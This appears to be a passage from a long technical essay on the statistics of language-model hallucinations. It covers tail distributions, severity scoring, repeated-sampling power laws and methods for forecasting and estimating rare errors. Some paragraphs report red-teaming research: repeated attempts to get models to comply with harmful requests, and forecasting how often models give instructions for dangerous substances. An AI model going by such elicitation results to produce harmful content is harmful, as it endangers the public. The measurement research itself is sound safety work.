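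Mixing can happen within one prompt as well, and then the heavy tail is real. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) gives a derivation for answer length. If an answer stops with probability q after each token, the chance that it continues past n tokens is about e^(−qn). Some answers settle into a path with a low q, such as a long list. If the density of q near zero is c · q^(α − 1), averaging over the paths gives

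P(length > n) ≈ ∫ c · q^(α − 1) · e^(−qn) dq = c · Γ(α) / n^α

where Γ is the gamma function. This is a power law for a single prompt, up to the token limit. The amount of false text could behave the same way if some answers enter a fictional passage that they rarely leave.

The paper also comes close to the design that hallucination research needs. It took 1,000 prompts from real chats, drew 100 answers to each, and fitted distributions to the answer lengths separately for each prompt. An exponential passed a goodness-of-fit test for 10.7% of the prompts and a log-normal for 60.3%. The log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows Student's t-distribution, did best, passing for 93.1%.

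That is good evidence that answers to many single prompts vary more in length than an exponential allows, but it doesn't establish a power law, because the comparison did not include one and 100 answers per prompt are few. The log-t tail is also more extreme than the derivation predicts, since it falls more slowly than any power of x and has an infinite mean. It can only describe lengths below the limit.

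### ERRORQUAKE

Wang's ERRORQUAKE is the most detailed attempt so far to fit tails to the severity of hallucinations. A language model wrote its 10,000 queries, which cover eight subjects at five levels of difficulty. Wang tested 21 models, and two judge models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, neither of which had written it. A wrong middle name scores about 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, an answer built around the wrong law 3, and an invented court case 4. If the two scores were within one point of each other, Wang averaged them. Otherwise a third judge scored the answer and Wang took the median.

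Three people also scored 519 answers. The reliability of their averaged scores was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and their ranking correlated well with the judges' (0.89). Pairs of judges agreed much less, with a weighted kappa of only 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In a smaller pilot with one human rater, the judges flagged every answer that the rater scored 2.5 or higher, but the rater gave such a score to only 18% of the answers they flagged.

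Wang fitted several families to each model's scores and chose the best with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters:

| Best-fitting family | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Stretched exponential | 13 |
| Truncated power law | 4 |
| Exponential | 4 |
| Pure power law | 0 |

The 0–4 scale has only eight positive values, too few to distinguish these curves with much confidence. The fits are still evidence against a pure power law in the scores.

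Wang's main claim is that models with similar error rates have different slopes b. On the judges' scores, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates and slopes with non-overlapping 95% intervals. On what Wang calls human-consensus scores, 85 pairs did.

The slopes are hard to interpret because Wang's method chose a separate threshold for each model. In the full run, it fitted DeepSeek-V3.2 to all errors scoring at least 0.5, but Ministral-14B only to those scoring at least 2.5. The first slope mostly describes small mistakes and the second describes serious ones. This matters for the pair with slopes of 0.655 and 1.122, which come from an earlier run of about 4,000 queries. Converting that run's published rates back to counts gives:

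| Severity score | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 2.5 | 44 | 73 |
| At least 3 | 17 | 17 |
| At least 3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek had at most as many severe errors as Ministral at each of these levels, even though its lower slope is supposed to indicate a heavier tail. Between 2.5 and 3.5, both models' counts fell at nearly the same rate, equivalent to slopes of 1.3 and 1.4. Those slopes are rough because there were only two or three answers at the upper level, but they don't suggest a large difference.

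Several of Wang's own checks failed too:

- With the default thresholds, larger models tended to have lower slopes, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope. With a fixed threshold of 1.5, the correlation was +0.84. Wang suggests that larger models make fewer small mistakes, but that a greater share of their errors are serious. That may be true, but a single slope can't describe both patterns.
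- Merging the nine score levels into seven left a rank correlation of only 0.43 with the original order of the models. With five levels, it was 0.16.
- Wang predicted how many answers from each model would score 3 or higher. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for only four models and were too low for the other 17.
- In a hand check of 340 answers that had scored 2, a third deserved 0 or 0.5. Judges often penalized correct answers for being wordy or heavily qualified.

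ERRORQUAKE took one greedy answer per query, so a model whose answer to each prompt never varied could produce the same distribution of scores. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and its central comparison needs an independent analysis that uses the same threshold for every model before anyone relies on it.

### From severity scores to harm

A thin tail in scores can become a fat tail in harm. Suppose that the share of answers scoring at least s is

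P(S ≥ s) = C · 10^(−bs)

which is an exponential tail. Suppose also that each extra point on the scale means ten times as much harm, so that H = 10^S in some unit. An answer then causes harm of at least x exactly when its score is at least log₁₀ x, so

P(H ≥ x) = C · 10^(−b · log₁₀ x) = C · x^(−b)

This is a power law with α = b. Earthquakes are similar, since magnitude is a logarithmic scale and the energy released follows a power law.

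If we take Wang's slopes at face value, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have α = 0.655, so its average harm would be infinite. Ministral-14B would have α = 1.122, so its average harm would be finite but the variance would be infinite.

The ceiling removes both infinities, because with a maximum score of 4, harm can't exceed 10,000 units. If scores follow the exponential from 0 upwards and anything above 4 counts as 4, the average harm is about 68 units for a slope of 0.655 and 6.5 for a slope of 1.122. Raising the ceiling to 6 increases these averages to about 339 and 7.7. With the lower slope, the average depends mostly on where the scale ends, which its designer chose. An invented court case and a fabricated drug dose that kills someone might both score 4, so the scale can't show how far harm extends beyond that score.

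The factor of ten is an assumption as well. If each point multiplies harm by g, then

α = b / log₁₀ g

With g = 2, the exponents are 2.2 and 3.7, so both variances are finite. With g = 100, they are 0.33 and 0.56, so both averages are infinite. If harm is instead proportional to the score, it has no fat tail. Wang's rubric doesn't specify how much harm a point represents, so it doesn't support any particular g.

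The exponential is also only an approximation. If the scores follow a stretched exponential with exponent β, the harm tail is

P(H ≥ x) ≈ e^(−λ(log₁₀ x)^β)

This falls faster than every power law when β is above 1, and more slowly than every power law when β is below 1. A small bend in the scores therefore changes the kind of tail harm has, and nine levels of severity are too coarse to measure it.

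Converting severity scores to harm also magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose every answer has the same true severity and the judge's scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of half a point. With g = 10, the measured harm would be log-normal, and about 2.5% of answers would appear at least 9.5 times as harmful as they are, so the judge's noise alone would produce a heavy tail.

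### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here samples many responses to one prompt, scores each hallucination for severity, and tests whether the scores have a fat tail. *Robust Length Prediction* and the work on scheduling come closest. They sample each prompt repeatedly, but they measure response length.

A good prompt would produce errors that vary in kind and have a natural unit of cost. Freeman and colleagues' system for diagnosing heating and cooling equipment suggests a suitable task, because an engineer could estimate the cost of following each wrong diagnosis. Asking for Kalai's birthday would be useless, since every wrong date does about the same harm.

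The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Fix the prompt, the model version and all settings, and write down the situation of an imaginary user who acts on the answer. This keeps differences between users out of the measurement.
2. Draw a few hundred pilot samples to estimate p and see what kinds of error occur.
3. Before drawing more, fix the rule for choosing the threshold, the list of distributions to compare and the smallest difference that would matter.
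4. Draw the main samples in several batches, with a token limit high enough that few answers reach it.
5. Group the answers by the false claims they contain. Have two experts, working separately, estimate the cost of each distinct claim or combination of claims in dollars, with no upper limit.
6. Fit the tail for this prompt alone, and repeat the fit with each expert's estimates.
7. Repeat the experiment on other prompts chosen in advance, without pooling the results.

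Grouping keeps the experts' work manageable. A judge could do it, with the experts checking every claim in the tail.

The number of samples needed depends on p. Collecting 1,000 hallucinations above a threshold that one in ten exceeds would take about 33,000 samples at p = 30%, or 60 million tokens at the 1,800 tokens per sample in Broadwater's experiments. At p = 1%, it would take a million samples and 1.8 billion tokens, so it makes sense to start with a prompt that often produces hallucinations.

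Rare-event methods might reduce the number of samples needed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers in stages. Each stage keeps the most extreme fraction of cases, generates new cases near them, and raises the threshold for what counts as extreme. If a tenth of the cases pass each of three stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, but each stage only requires finding cases that occur one time in ten.

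Their method varies the prompt and uses greedy decoding. For a fixed prompt, one could instead store partial answers that seem to be heading towards a severe error and continue each many times. This would need a way to score unfinished answers, and with a poor score the approach would save little computation.

Even a very large sample may not show whether the tail is fat. If 33,000 answers contain only six distinct errors, the harm takes only six values, and the thousand exceedances may be one very harmful error repeated a thousand times. Fitting α to them would be meaningless. The tail is fat over a useful range only if further sampling keeps finding new errors that are much worse than the earlier ones, so the results should include the number of distinct errors above the threshold as well as the number of answers.

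If the experiment covered enough prompts, the results could also be used to forecast the worst of many new ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for harmful answers, by first estimating a risk for each query. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If 99.9% of queries are below τ, a set of 1,000 new ones has a 63% chance of containing at least one above it. This assumes that the new queries come from the same source as the old ones. The forecast also separates variation among samples of one query from variation between queries, because each query's risk is calculated from its own samples before queries are compared.

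## What the tail means for rare and costly errors

### One prompt used many times

A rare error becomes likely once people use a prompt often enough, with no fat tail involved. If p = 0.0001 and people use the prompt 10,000 times, the chance of at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

The expected number of errors is one, and the chance of five or more is 0.4%. After 30,000 uses, the chance of at least one error is 95%.

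Small tests can't rule out a hallucination rate as low as p = 0.0001, because 300 samples at that rate contain no hallucinations 97% of the time. To keep the chance of any hallucination in 10,000 uses below 1%, p has to be below about one in a million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 3 million samples with no hallucinations.

### Searching for rare events

A low error rate can also be too high when the model is looking for something even rarer. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, the epidemiologist Kucharski imagines a model that searches each day's news reports for an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing that day. The model is wrong 1% of the time, whether by missing a real event or inventing one.

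The event occurs on 100 of 100,000 days, and the model flags 99 of those 100. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 days without the event. About ten out of eleven flags are therefore false, even though the model is right on 99% of days. If the event occurred on 1 day in 100, half of the flags would be false, and if it occurred on 1 day in 10, 8% would be.

Running the search twice and accepting only events flagged both times might help. If the model's mistakes are independent, about 98 real events and 10 false ones remain, so 91% of the remaining flags are real. But if half of the false alarms recur because something in that day's reports misleads the model, about 500 false ones remain and only 16% of the flags are real. Which case applies depends on how p varies between prompts, and Kucharski's 1% can't show that because it is an average from a leaderboard for summarizing short documents.

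### When prompts differ

Suppose that p varies between prompts according to a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has the density

f(p) = p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b)

and the mean a/(a + b). B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A prompt with rate p produces no hallucinations in n samples with probability (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the density by this factor only changes b to b + n, so the average over all prompts is

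P(none in n) = B(a, b + n) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + n)/Γ(a + b + n)]

For large x, Γ(x + a)/Γ(x) is close to x^a. Therefore

P(none in n) ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · n^(−a)

This is a power law, although the probability falls exponentially for every single prompt. With a = 1 and b = 99, the exact formula is simply 99/(99 + n). The table compares three cases with the same average rate of 1%:

| Samples per prompt | Every prompt has p = 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.5, 49.5) |
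| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 22% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 1% | 7% |

Each entry is the share of prompts that have not yet produced a hallucination. The number of samples until the first hallucination therefore has a fat tail with exponent a, and its mean is infinite when a ≤ 1. The tail comes from the many prompts with very low hallucination rates, which can go many samples without an error. This is good for their users but makes testing difficult.

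Suppose a prompt from the Beta(1, 99) group produces no hallucinations in 1,000 samples. Its hallucination rate now follows a Beta(1, 1099) distribution, with a mean of 0.09%. The chance of at least one hallucination in the next 10,000 uses is 1 − 1,099/11,099, or 90%.

Real failure rates can be spread out like this. In Broadwater and Broadwater's safety tests, Qwen had not failed on 73% of prompts after 150 samples of each.

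The power law applies only when people use the same prompts repeatedly. If every use involves a new, randomly chosen prompt, the chance of no hallucinations in n uses is (1 − average p)^n, however the rates are distributed. But that average is hard to estimate. If one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do, a test of 1,000 random prompts will miss the problem about 90% of the time, and taking more samples of each prompt won't help.

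### The theorem on repeated attempts

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the Beta result in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They wanted to explain a puzzle about success rates. Earlier researchers had given models many attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, k, even though the chance that all k attempts at any one problem fail should fall exponentially.

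Let s be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of s across problems is close to C · s^(a − 1) near zero, then for large k

−ln(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ C · Γ(a) · k^(−a)

When nearly all problems have a solution, the left side almost equals the share of problems still unsolved. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in k implies a power law in the density near zero. For a Beta distribution, C · Γ(a) equals Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), the same constant as above.

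They checked this on existing data from Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to make several models comply with 159 harmful requests. In both cases the curve for each problem or request was exponential, while the average usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every harmful request worked on it within the number of attempts allowed, leaving no group of very resistant requests to slow the average down.

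The theorem also applies to hallucinations because it requires only independent samples and a fixed probability for each prompt. If a hallucination counts as a "success", the theorem describes how slowly errors emerge on apparently safe prompts. Counting correct answers as successes instead gives the result for prompts where p, the probability of hallucination, is close to 1 and a correct answer may take thousands of samples to appear.

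Hallucination rates could easily have a different distribution near zero from the one seen on benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to interesting patterns. If some prompts have a hallucination rate of exactly zero, the share of prompts without an error levels off as the number of samples grows. If every prompt has a rate above some positive minimum, that share eventually falls exponentially.

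The density near zero is hard to measure because 150 samples can't distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.001%. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution whose total probability below the smallest measurable rate matches the share of prompts observed there. On artificial data, this reduced the relative error in the exponent roughly tenfold compared with fitting a line to the average curve. They report that the method works well even when the assumed distribution is somewhat wrong. Still, the exponent depends heavily on the assumed family of distributions, because the data show only how many prompts fall below the smallest measurable rate, not how their rates vary.

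### Measured rates for single prompts

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026), Ricco, Onofri and colleagues provide the most useful data on hallucination rates for single prompts. They asked ten open-weight models (7 to 32 billion parameters) 200 questions, such as who won the Monaco Grand Prix in 2022. Each model answered each question 150 times at a temperature of 1, giving 300,000 answers, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled for about $176.

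| Model | Average hallucination rate | Standard deviation across prompts | Prompts excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 66.4% | 23.5 points | 20.5% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 73.4% | 14.2 points | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.4% | 12.3 points | 18.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 86.9% | 10.0 points | 41.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.6% | 7.1 points | 27.0% |
| Average of all ten | 80.9% | 12.5 points | 22.3% |

Chance alone doesn't explain the differences between prompts. If every prompt had the same rate, the standard deviation would be about 4 points for Phi-4 and 3 for Mistral.

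These rates are much higher than one should expect from a current chatbot. The models had only been pretrained, not trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for extensive, detailed answers, which gave the models more chances to make a false claim. The judge also counted an answer as hallucinated if it didn't address the question. Some questions asked who won events that didn't take place, such as Wimbledon and the Eurovision Song Contest in 2020.

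Ricco and colleagues excluded prompts with fewer than five correct answers or fewer than five hallucinated ones. This suited their comparison of the two kinds of answer, but it removed nearly all prompts with hallucination rates below 3% or above 97%, which are the ones needed to tell whether there is a power law at either end. The published averages don't show how many of the excluded prompts had almost all correct answers and how many had almost all hallucinated ones.

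They also argue that a model which sometimes answers correctly must know the answer, so its hallucinations are failures to retrieve it. Five correct answers out of 150 are weak evidence of knowledge. One question asks which country won the Six Nations rugby championship, and a model that guessed at random among the six teams would be right about 25 times in 150. Judging errors could also account for a few apparently correct answers. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of 1,000 answers, and if it wrongly accepted only 4% of false answers, a prompt with p = 1 would appear to have about six correct ones.

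### Facts that the training data rarely contain

Part of the variation between prompts comes from how often the training data mention a fact. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this to derive a minimum error rate. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Their argument has four steps:

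1. By the Good–Turing estimate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next fact from the same source is one the training data never contained.
2. A calibrated model gives these unseen facts about as much total probability as they have in reality.
3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and there are vastly more false ones.
4. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

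In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

average error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr is the share of them whose prompt appears exactly once with a real answer. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures the model's miscalibration. With sr = 20%, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the minimum is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%. With a million examples, the correction for N grows to about 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8%.

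The facts that appeared once serve to estimate how many others never appeared, but they don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong. A model that memorized every birthday in its training data and guessed the rest at random would come close to the minimum. Its hallucination rate would be 0 for every birthday it had seen and 364/365, or 99.7%, for every other. These rates would differ greatly between prompts but would not follow a power law near zero. Real models memorize imperfectly, so their rates probably fall between these extremes.

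More training data may not remove the problem because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, in many collections with power-law frequencies a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. But their argument gives no reason for a model to invent the titles of well-known books or get arithmetic wrong, so those errors need another explanation, such as a model too small to store everything.

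The minimum applies to models after the first stage of training, when they tend to be well calibrated. Later training can reduce calibration, and the term δ then lowers the minimum, possibly to zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

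A company that has tested a thousand prompts may want to know how bad the worst of a hundred thousand will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) answers this kind of question with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The paper measures each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that one sample shows a particular unwanted behaviour. For hallucination, this probability is p.

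Because p can't exceed 1, they first convert it to a score that has no upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that the far end of the scores behaves like that of a Gumbel distribution, a common limit for the maximum of many random values. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, this means that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ cψ + d

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert ψ back to p. For the worst prompt, −ln p falls as a power of n, so plotting it against n on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. This doesn't mean p itself has a fat tail.

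For example, suppose the fitted line gives a worst rate p of 0.1% for 100 prompts and 1% for 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst rate is 4.6% for 10,000 prompts, 13% for 100,000 and 26% for a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests they calculated the probability of one specific harmful text, which is fast because it doesn't require sampling. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. A log-normal fitted to all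 the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

A smaller experiment is closer to what would be needed for hallucinations. Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a keyword indicating useful instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.5. But they included only substances for which the worst of 100 prompts had a rate below 50%. The probabilities were also much larger than in the main test, which makes a large logarithmic error less likely.

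Risk comes from all the prompts people use, not only the worst one. If each of 10,000 prompts has a failure rate of 0.0001 and people use each one once, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, the same as for one such prompt used 10,000 times. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average logarithmic error of 1.3 when they had 1,000 test prompts.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, and that ten scores are enough to represent the tail. With so few scores, a different test set can give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, whereas popular systems receive millions or billions of prompts.

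If a model makes self-consistent errors on 3% of prompts, a test of 100 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one with a hallucination rate near 1. The worst rate can't get much higher than that, so there is little left to forecast. The method would be more useful for a narrower event, such as an invented drug dose above a dangerous level. Even then, someone should check the ten highest-scoring prompts by hand to catch judging errors.

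### Events too rare to sample

Ordinary sampling takes about 100 million samples to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 10%. Importance sampling can reduce this number by drawing from a different distribution in which the event is common, then weighting each observation by its original probability divided by its new one.

Suppose the original model makes a particular error in one in a million answers, a modified model makes it in 10%, and each such answer is 100,000 times as likely under the modified model. A thousand samples from the modified model would contain about 100 errors, each with a weight of 1/100,000. Adding the weights and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in a million for the original model, with a relative error of about 10%. In practice the weights vary, sometimes so much that a few answers dominate the estimate.

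Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using very small models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random text and estimated how often a chosen token would be the top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion runs, and limited each method to 65,536 runs.

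"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. One extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

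Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined this comparison. Wu and Hilton had scored each estimate by

loss = (true value/estimate) − ln(true value/estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which nobody has in a real application. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest events, because none of the inputs it sampled caused them.

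Parulekar and Liu introduced a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also proposed a method that searches the space of activations in stages. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from recombining activations, which tended to be too high, especially for the rarest events. When the loss penalized both mistakes about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombining activations did better because its estimates were usually too high. The choice of method therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm.

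None of these tests involved hallucinations, and both papers varied the input while always taking the model's top prediction. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that is closer to repeated sampling. It keeps the prompt fixed, samples answers from a model steered towards harmful ones, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would give harmful answers. A similar approach might work for rare fabrications, but it would need the probabilities of whole answers and a reliable way to label those answers.

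### When a few errors carry most of the cost

So far every hallucination has counted the same. If harm has a fat tail, most errors may matter little while a few account for much of the total. Suppose that the harm H from a hallucination follows a Pareto distribution, a pure power law above some minimum. For α > 1, the share of total harm that comes from the worst fraction q of errors is

q^(1 − 1/α)

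For an exponential distribution starting at zero, it is

q · (1 + ln(1/q))

With α = 1.5 and q = 0.01, the Pareto formula gives 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%. The exponential formula gives about 6%.

| Distribution of harm | Share from the worst 1% | Share from the worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 6% | 33% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 5% | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 32% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
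| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 46% | 68% |

Harm becomes heavily concentrated in the worst 1% of errors as α approaches 1. With α = 3, the worst 1% account for slightly less of the total than under an exponential distribution, so a fat tail does not always mean that they dominate. No study has measured α for the harm from hallucinations, so the value 1.5 is an illustration.

In the earlier example, each hallucination costs at least $100, the average is $300, and α = 1.5. The worst 1% cost more than $2,154 each. A test that finds 100 hallucinations has a 37% chance of including none of these. When that happens, the estimated average cost will be about $238, or 21% too low. If costs followed an exponential distribution, missing the worst 1% would lower the estimate by only about 5%.

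The larger an error is, the more likely a small test is to miss it. The worst 0.1% of hallucinations cost more than $10,000 each and account for 10% of the total cost, but 90% of tests with 100 hallucinations will include none of them. When one appears, it adds at least $100 to the test's average. Most small tests will therefore underestimate the average, and a few will greatly overestimate it.

The usual standard error does little to reveal this problem. With α = 1.5, the true variance is infinite, and the error in the average shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). Making the estimate ten times as precise therefore takes 1,000 times as many hallucinations, compared with 100 times as many if the variance were finite.

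The worst loss also grows faster with use under a Pareto distribution than under an exponential one. With a Pareto distribution and α = 1.5, one hallucination in 100 causes a loss above $2,154, and one in 10,000 causes a loss above about $46,000. With an exponential distribution and the same $300 average, the thresholds are about $1,400 and $2,800. If a company expanded a small trial to a hundred times as many users, its typical worst loss would double in the exponential case but grow more than twentyfold in the Pareto case.

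### What to report besides the rate

The model with the lower hallucination rate can be the wrong choice. Suppose model A hallucinates 1% of the time and the costs of its errors follow the Pareto distribution above. Model B hallucinates 3% of the time, and its error costs are exponentially distributed with a mean of $100. Both models' errors cost $3 per use on average. Over 10,000 uses, however, A has about a 10% chance of at least one loss above $10,000, while B has practically none. B is the better choice for a user who could not survive such a loss.

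An evaluator who publishes the following figures would let readers make that kind of choice:

- The number of prompts, the number of samples per prompt, and the count of hallucinations for each prompt. An average alone hides how the errors are spread.
- An upper limit for p as well as an estimate, converted to the expected number of uses. A limit of 1% still allows 100 hallucinations in 10,000 uses.
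- The largest losses, what each error was, and the share of the total that the single worst one carries. If removing one error halves the average cost, the average is not a reliable guide to future costs.
- The average cost with losses capped at several levels. In the Pareto example, it is $257 with a cap of $2,154, $280 with a cap of $10,000 and $300 with no cap. If the average keeps rising noticeably as the cap rises, rare losses matter.
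- The number of distinct errors among the costly ones, and how the evaluator labelled them.

If the test contains too few costly errors to estimate α, the evaluator can calculate the expected loss for several plausible values instead. With a minimum cost of $100, the average cost of a hallucination is $150 for α = 3, $300 for α = 1.5 and $600 for α = 1.2. At a hallucination rate of p = 1% over 10,000 uses, the expected total ranges from $15,000 to $60,000, depending on α.
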